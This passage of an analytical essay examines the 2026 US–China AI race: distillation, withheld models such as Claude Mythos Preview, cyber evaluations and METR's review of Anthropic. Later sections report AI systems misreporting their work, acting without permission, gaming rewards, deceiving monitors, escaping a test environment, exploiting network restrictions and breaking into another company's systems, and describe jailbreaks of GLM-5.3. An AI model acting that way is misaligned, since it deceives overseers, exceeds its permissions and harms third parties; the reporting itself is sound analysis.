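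The US government took up the accusations. In April the White House alleged "industrial-scale" distillation, and in September three security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Between those two events, the White House's science policy director accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as performing near the frontier and costing 40% less. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the official offered no public proof, and Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. Moonshot's reply is a fair answer about Fable 5, but it doesn't address the earlier Claude models that Anthropic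 had complained about in February.

Chinese officials haven't denied that distillation happens. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended it to American officials as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments (Reuters reporting in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In August, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, presented distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI open to the whole world. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a "widely accepted industry technique".

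Distillation is a standard technique. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. The American complaint is about using false or resold accounts to build a competitor, which the labs' terms of service forbid. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that companies have built software to automate distillation and that Beijing encourages the practice as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Those documents mostly concern small models for particular jobs, so they support the claim that distillation is common more strongly than the claim that it explains the progress of China's best models.

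### Cutting the followers off

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and that they might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue.

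The reduction is less decisive than it sounds. If distillers could still get 10% of the messages they took in the five months Anthropic described, they would have 18 million, more than in the whole February disclosure. With 1% they would have 1.8 million, more than twice as many as the examples DeepSeek used to improve its small mathematics model, though a message and a training example aren't the same thing. Also, Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the figure would fall whether distillers stopped or just hid better.

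Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on those reconstructions improved greatly. In coding, the follower may not need the reasoning. A developer who uses Claude to edit files and run tests can record those actions, because they happen on the developer's own machine.

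A lab could close most of these routes by selling nothing. If it does sell, it has to choose between income and secrecy, and Anthropic's 5 to 7% is probably small compared with the cost of stricter limits on access.

Tom's Hardware reports that by November DeepSeek was having trouble with the new safeguards and that the gap could grow to nine months. But the US government had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in Asian data centres, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it had lost computing power. Both changes came at about the same time, so if the gap grows, we won't be able to tell from the gap alone how much the crackdown on distillation contributed.

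### What drafting is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated the share of the American lead that followers make up through distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the calculation has three steps.

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, even after counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have improved with computing power in the past, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.
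3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP bases this on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1.

The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch AI measured. 80,000 Hours adds that distillation is worth as much to Chinese labs as having four times as many chips. This follows from the first two steps, because capabilities rise with each doubling of computing power. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, or four times the computing power.

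IFP's conclusion depends heavily on the first two steps. Parrack put the American advantage at nine to one rather than 16 to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's figures imply about 11 months. The difference between each implied lead and the measured lag is the part that chips don't explain.

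| Assumption | Lead implied by chips | Unexplained, if the lag is 7 months | Unexplained, if the lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the compute, IFP's conversion | 10 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 16 times, IFP's conversion | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 16 times, tenfold = one year | 14 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 16 times, tenfold = two years | 29 months | 22 months | 20 months |

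The unexplained part includes every form of drafting and whatever Chinese labs invented themselves. It ranges from one month to almost two years, so the close match between IFP's result and Epoch AI's measurement may be partly luck.

The last column includes the two months that ChinaTalk adds to the lag for unreleased American models. ChinaTalk also suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. Together, these two adjustments are hard to reconcile with IFP's figures. If the true lag is nine months and drafting shortens it by at least 6.5, Chinese labs would be at least 15.5 months behind without drafting, but IFP's conversion gives only 13.

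Another weak point is that the 16-to-one ratio covers all the labs' computing power, including what they use to serve customers. American labs have far more customers, so their advantage in research and training may be smaller. But their advantage could grow if Chinese labs lost access to rented chips. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If ending such rentals halved Chinese labs' computing power, then by IFP's conversion the American lead would grow by about three months.

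Other estimates are of a similar size. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. Epoch AI and IFP both looked at DeepSeek's R1 experiments, so their estimates aren't fully independent, and Epoch AI warns that the savings differed enormously between a mathematics test and a science test. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) asks policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. A few months is a reasonable guess on this evidence, but national policy shouldn't depend on an estimate as precise as 6.5 months.

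### Whether a follower can overtake

If drafting saves followers several months, a leader can slow them by revealing less. A follower that drafts gets much of its help from the leader, and the leader can withdraw some of that help by blocking rivals from distilling its models or by holding models back from release. In Kokotajlo's comparison of two cars, by contrast, the wind blew on both and neither driver controlled it.

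IFP's figures give a rough idea of what would happen if distillation stopped completely. Chinese labs would keep what they had already copied, but would need another 6.5 months to reach that level with their own chips alone. In the extreme case, their best models would not improve for half a year while the American ones did, and would then trail by 13 months. The real slowdown would be milder, because labs can build on the models they have. Beren also argues that China has plenty of experts who could write training data instead, and that labs distil mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. On that view, blocking distillation raises a follower's costs more than it limits what the follower can do.

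Some Chinese executives think copying is bad for China in the long run. In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division not to distil any models but its own. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, relayed in the Chinese AI newsletter AI Under Heaven, Zhang said that distilling Claude would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap" but make it hard to go further. Another report said that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The company had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, so the new rule changed less than it seemed to. Still, Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it did without distillation, which is some evidence that distillation helps the firms that use it.

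DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in 2024, when he said China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. A source quoted by AI Under Heaven said DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

Chinese labs have also produced important ideas of their own. DeepSeek developed a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the parts of a text to one another. Chan told a US House committee in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chan also pointed to the large share of Chinese researchers at the leading AI conferences. Such counts can overstate China's strength if they go by country of origin, since most Chinese researchers who join American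 institutions stay there. Epoch AI thinks labs with more computing power are, if anything, more likely to find the next big idea, because testing ideas takes chips. OpenAI and Google developed most of the largest advances.

A distilled model isn't always worse than the model it learned from. The White House said in April that such models only appear to match the originals on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. This fits Beren's account. If copied answers only get a model started and it then improves through its own trial and error, the original's ability doesn't limit how good it can become. A follower could overtake the leader in one skill with enough reinforcement learning, but overtaking it in all skills would take far more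 chips than Chinese labs have. The shortage of chips therefore probably does more than copying to keep China in second place.

Recursive self-improvement could free followers from having to copy the leader, or it could leave them further behind. AI Under Heaven suggests that if a Chinese lab distilled a model able to improve itself, China would never need to copy again. This is Whitfill's GPT-8 argument, except that the follower would start with an imperfect copy instead of the model itself. But researchers at Chinese labs have suggested that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers never build. Cutting distillers off would give them a stronger reason to build it. ByteDance is already trying to become more self-sufficient, and unlike some of its Chinese rivals, it has other income, so it can afford to offer inferior models in the meantime.

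## Claude Mythos and other models held back from release

The simplest way to stop followers from copying a model is to keep it off the market. Anthropic came close to doing this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, although it said it was worried about hackers rather than rivals.

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was then OpenAI's research director and insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to an article in Mint. OpenAI released smaller versions first. Two young researchers published their own copy of the model in August, and OpenAI released the full version in November, nine months after announcing it. GPT-2 did little visible harm after its release, so people had some reason to be sceptical when Amodei gave a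 similar warning seven years later.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. It also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer.

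Anthropic limited the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output, which Mint puts at five times the price of the model's predecessor, Opus. Anthropic hoped to sell models this strong widely eventually, but only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

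Google competes directly with Anthropic, but it got to use Mythos Preview and also offered the model to other participants through its cloud service. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* points out that OpenAI was left out. Including Google makes sense if everyone shares the danger, because a security hole in Google's browser also threatens Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic also gave up little by including Google, since Google could run the model without learning how Anthropic had built it. Distillation was still possible in principle, but a few dozen named organisations are much easier to watch than thousands of false accounts.

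Anthropic therefore withheld access from only some people. It also described the model's abilities in detail, which let every rival know that such a model was possible, an odd choice if it was trying to protect a lead. Mint suggests a commercial motive, since Anthropic gains when people think its model is far better than earlier ones, and its annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion. But Google had no reason to flatter a competitor, so its participation is decent evidence that the danger was real.

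In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that participants in the project had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore need a head start long enough to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.

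### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. CFR relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

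Only 23 days after the Mythos announcement, AISI published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-5.5's two successes and Mythos's three could easily be luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos.

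| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview | Finishes the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| 30 April | 23 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 of 10 |
| 13 May | 36 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| 23 July | 107 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| 14 August | 129 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu, open-weight) | Nearly equals the April Mythos Preview at building exploits |

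The dates are those of the test results, except for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, where they are the dates of the announcements.

OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 23 days, so it must have been well on the way to GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced anything. Keeping Mythos Preview off the market therefore did nothing to slow Anthropic's nearest rival. Like Groves in the 1940s, Anthropic overestimated its lead because it couldn't see what the other side had, in this case an unreleased model.

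Anthropic, the leader, also kept improving its model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.

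OpenAI's arrival ended Anthropic's head start over its rivals, but defenders kept theirs over attackers. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public versions of its models and gave versions with looser guardrails only to vetted defenders. To catch up, attackers needed an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines with the safeguards removed.

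The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 finished the network attack once but got full control of the target on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The leading American models got full control on 20.

GLM-5.3 did much better. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and got working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model built an exploit from two known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a Chinese competitor look dangerous, but it also had an interest in showing that its own model was still well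 ahead, and these results show that it was not.

Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months on exploit building. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a similar estimate from the US government, which put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading US systems. Epoch AI's index of cyber skills puts the lag at six to seven months. Counted back from August, that would place GLM-5.3 level with American models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. By that broader measure, the head start hadn't ended when GLM-5.3 came out. Four months is still a reasonable figure for planning, because an attacker with one working exploit doesn't need the other skills in the index.

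The Chinese side was also surprised. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June, Zhipu cofounder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year.

### Who paid for the restriction

Anthropic soon lost some of its freedom to decide who could use the model. In the spring the White House urged it not to widen access, on national security grounds. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries and released an updated model, Mythos 5. The US government put export controls on Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to take it offline. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for some American organisations once the government approved. Bostrom had predicted something like this when he wrote that figures on capability help governments see when to step in.

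Most customers waited about two months for a model of the same generation, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June. Fable 5 shares its underlying design with Mythos 5, according to ForkLog, but has safety restrictions that Mythos 5 lacks.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that the restrictions kept defenders from using the best American model just as attackers got open-weight models that were nearly as good. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran into this problem in July. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, it tried to investigate with American models, but their guardrails blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October Anthropic had moved some way towards Saxe's position, with a programme that lets security teams apply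 for one of three levels of access.

Saxe's complaint is strongest for the summer, when open-weight models were catching up. In April no attacker had anything comparable to Mythos Preview, and releasing it to everyone would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day.

### Unreleased models in autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. It did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models instead, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

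OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its newest model had little to do with protecting a lead. The company was competing hard with Anthropic for software developers, and it gave up a product that was better than its existing one at long tasks and at writing. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. The statement, which Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) carries in full, implies that a model can fall short of the bar for customers and still be good enough for OpenAI's own staff.

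In November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that many employees thought too powerful to release safely. The report, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Their main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and that the most advanced models were giving their human monitors deceptive explanations. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many existing safety methods.

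According to the Axios report, an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

### What a lab gains by keeping a model to itself

Faster research is the obvious benefit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge paper, which found that Anthropic's own systems were doing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1% five months earlier.

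However, a lab can also get that help from a model it sells. If it keeps the model internal, it can do research on the chips that would have served customers, and its rivals can't use the model for their own research or distil it. But the lab gives up the income from selling the model, which pays for the next one, so it would probably do this for long only if it expected the internal research to be worth more than that income. A lab that thinks it has a near-decisive lead might well expect that.

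In 2025 Kokotajlo, whose earlier work explained how hoarding ideas could keep a project ahead, argued that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. It would be unsafe because a small group inside one company would have to control the system without help from most of the world's experts, and unethical because the same few people could gain enormous power over everyone else, who might not find out until it was too late to object. This is consistent with his earlier work, because the secrecy that keeps a project ahead by stopping outsiders from using what it has learned also stops them from checking it.

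Tests that AISI published in September give his safety argument some support. In them, GPT-6 Astra, a released model, spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks much more often than two older OpenAI models. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered this if the company had withheld the model and turned testers away.

But a lab can decline to sell a model without keeping it secret. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced what the model could do, let a government institute test it and warned the companies whose software was at risk. A lab could do the same for every internal model, which would answer most of the objection about scrutiny and warn the public. It wouldn't do much about the lab's power, since the lab would still be the only one with the system. An outside institute can report that a company has a dangerous model, but it usually can't make the company share it or switch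 it off.

Employees who talk to the press are a partial substitute for outside scrutiny. Axios could publish its report because people at both labs talked. Some of their complaints were about their own executives, whom several expected to put profit before safety. Relying on such leaks would be unwise, particularly from a lab that has tightened security to stop theft.

### Why internal models aren't safe

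An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back releases even when that is costly. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support the first point. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company never meant to release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an internal cybersecurity test. In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to question a public chatbot, which new monitoring caught within 15 minutes. According to CFR, Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped from its test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so.

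Holding a model back protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It does much less to prevent a model from misbehaving on its own, and may make that danger worse if the lab gives the model more freedom internally than it would have in customers' hands. Since Anthropic earns its money by selling models, its reply could also serve as an excuse for releasing them. Training dangerous models more slowly and restricting what they can do inside the lab would address the risk from internal use better than selling them, which would put the models in customers' hands while they kept running in the lab.

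### Would longer delays preserve the American lead?

ChinaTalk expects the American lead over Chinese labs to hold steady, or even widen, if American labs keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Its reasoning is that Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. Many people would instead expect Chinese labs to use the extra time to catch up. But if learning from released models is worth about six months to Chinese labs, and American labs hold their models for an extra six, the loss would roughly offset the gain from the delay.

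The American lead can be measured by the best models each side has built (the true gap) or by the best models each side has on sale (the product gap). By ChinaTalk's figures, the true gap is about nine months and the product gap about seven, because American labs already keep their models in-house for longer than Chinese labs do. If American labs held each model back for another six months while Chinese labs kept releasing theirs immediately, the effect on the two gaps would depend on how much progress the Chinese labs lost as a result.

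| Progress Chinese labs lose | True gap | Product gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 7 months |

The true gap doesn't shrink in any row of the table, so the claim that delays preserve the American lead doesn't depend on a precise estimate of drafting. The size of the product gap does. If Chinese labs could manage without copying, customers would soon be choosing between American and Chinese models of nearly equal quality, and a longer delay would put Chinese models ahead. ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American labs lose wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. But wherever the customers went, American labs would have less to spend on chips and research, which the table doesn't include.

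The scenario also depends on all the leading American labs waiting. A follower needs only one good model to copy, and OpenAI had a public model close to Mythos Preview within weeks. A lab that delayed alone would lose customers to its American competitors and do little to slow Chinese labs.

Delaying a model's release would keep rivals from distilling it in the meantime, but they could still benefit from the lab's progress in other ways. Suppliers would still sell old training material cheaply, researchers would still change jobs, and spies would have more reason to steal a model that nobody could pay to use. Anthropic also says it has already cut what distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99%. If that is true and lasts, a delay would prevent less copying.

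Mythos Preview never went on general sale, yet an open-weight Chinese model nearly matched its ability to build exploits after four months. This is weak evidence about what would happen if every American lab held back, because Chinese labs could have learned from GPT-5.5 in the spring and perhaps from Fable 5 in June. It does show how hard that would be to arrange, since two labs reached the same level in the same month.

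The delay also would not make the models inside the labs safer. In ChinaTalk's scenario, testers would have more time before the public gets a model, which would help with problems like those in GPT-6.1 Astra. Meanwhile, the labs would be running models further ahead of anything outsiders had seen, and could use them to build the next ones.

### Early access for the Pentagon

In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) wants the American armed forces to use such a delay. The Pentagon builds its AI systems on commercial models, and Elbaum fears that rivals can distil a new model before the military has finished adapting it. Elbaum proposes stationing Pentagon staff inside the leading labs, where they could follow new capabilities months before release. If they saw a breakthrough coming, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public launch.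 As a precedent, Elbaum cites a recent executive order that sets up a framework for giving the federal government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release.

By the arithmetic above, thirty days of exclusive access would add at most about a month to the true gap. Elbaum doesn't say that a month would be enough, and adapting a model for military use could easily take longer. The staff inside the labs might matter more than the exclusive access, because they would give the government some of the warning that Kokotajlo fears it would lose. But the public would learn nothing, and the military would gain a capability nobody else had. The labs might also resist. Earlier in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked the label.

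Giving the military exclusive access would also have worked against Glasswing. Mint points out that the American government has long hoarded undiscovered software flaws, including flaws in American products, to use against its adversaries. Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws. If the Pentagon had been the only user for the first month, it would have had a reason to keep the most useful ones secret, and Apple, Microsoft and Google would have started repairs a month later.

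## What OpenAI and Anthropic revealed to competitors in late 2026

A lab can keep a model to itself and still tell people how good it is, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide how much to reveal about the pace of their progress. OpenAI published a series of internal measurements. Anthropic let outsiders study its research for eleven weeks, then removed much of the evidence from the public version of their report.

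### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Late in the month OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average, over the whole text, of

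−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Labs lower the score mainly in pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous body of text, before reinforcement learning and other methods turn it into a useful product.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
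|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

The middle column converts OpenAI's scores, assuming the company used natural logarithms, as is usual. Small differences in score compound over a passage. A model that scores 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 gives it.

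Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He wants labs to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. He considers this urgent because long-standing questions in mathematics began to be solved one after another once OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could have a similar run of results as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He also expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

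Most labs can't run their models on the test text because it is OpenAI's own internal code. Microsoft can, because it has access to the text and its models divide text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi, a commentator on AI. Microsoft now knows fairly precisely how far it trails OpenAI in pretraining, while other labs can see only the shape of OpenAI's curve.

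thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores. Scores then improve sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model does better still. A rival could infer that OpenAI has something better than what it sells, and that pretraining is producing gains again after a long flat stretch. The second inference is probably more useful because it shows rivals that an expensive approach works, as the destruction of Hiroshima did on a far larger scale. OpenAI added that most of the acceleration came from long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part from AI's own contributions, but it didn't explain what the research had found.

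### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items from METR that it thought were too sensitive.

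METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it. It began with Anthropic's version of the index Epoch AI uses to compare models, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with a doubling, but METR gave little weight to the highest estimates, from informal polls in which staff put their own speed-up at around 12 times. Staff had answered quickly, and one person working faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

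METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

The benchmark estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and a figure of 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers. METR said this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

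METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. People who knew only the public models could reasonably have believed that the pace had barely changed, and many did. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Rivals who relied on public models may have been just as surprised.

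### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's findings did depend on the redacted material.

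Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

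Some arithmetic shows how valuable such a roadmap could be. Suppose a follower would need six months at the old pace to reach the leader's present level. The leader speeds up for a year, and the follower either stays at the old pace or learns to speed up by the same factor from the start. The last two columns give how much longer the follower would need after that year to reach the level the leader had at the end of it.

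| Leader's speed-up | Follower keeps the old pace | Follower speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 30 months | 2 months |

At METR's central estimate, keeping the secret could mean a lead of 18 months instead of three. This is the most persuasive form of the argument for withholding, but it holds only if the roadmap would let the follower speed up.

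If most of the acceleration comes from using very capable AI for research, a lab without such an AI would get less from the roadmap. OpenAI has one, and its steep improvement in 2026 suggests that it had already worked out much of the roadmap itself. The redactions therefore probably protect Anthropic best against labs between these two cases, or against a strong rival that has missed a technique. The part of the speed-up that didn't come from AI may be the easiest to copy.

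The harm to readers is more certain. They can see that METR settled on a twofold acceleration, but the public numbers are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and readers can't examine the evidence that led METR to favour the middle. METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this because its view had changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that matters most for whether a lead could soon become decisive.

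Some redactions do less harm than this. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and found five redactions. METR thought that publishing those passages would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better. By November, however, the confidential material and the important material were largely the same.

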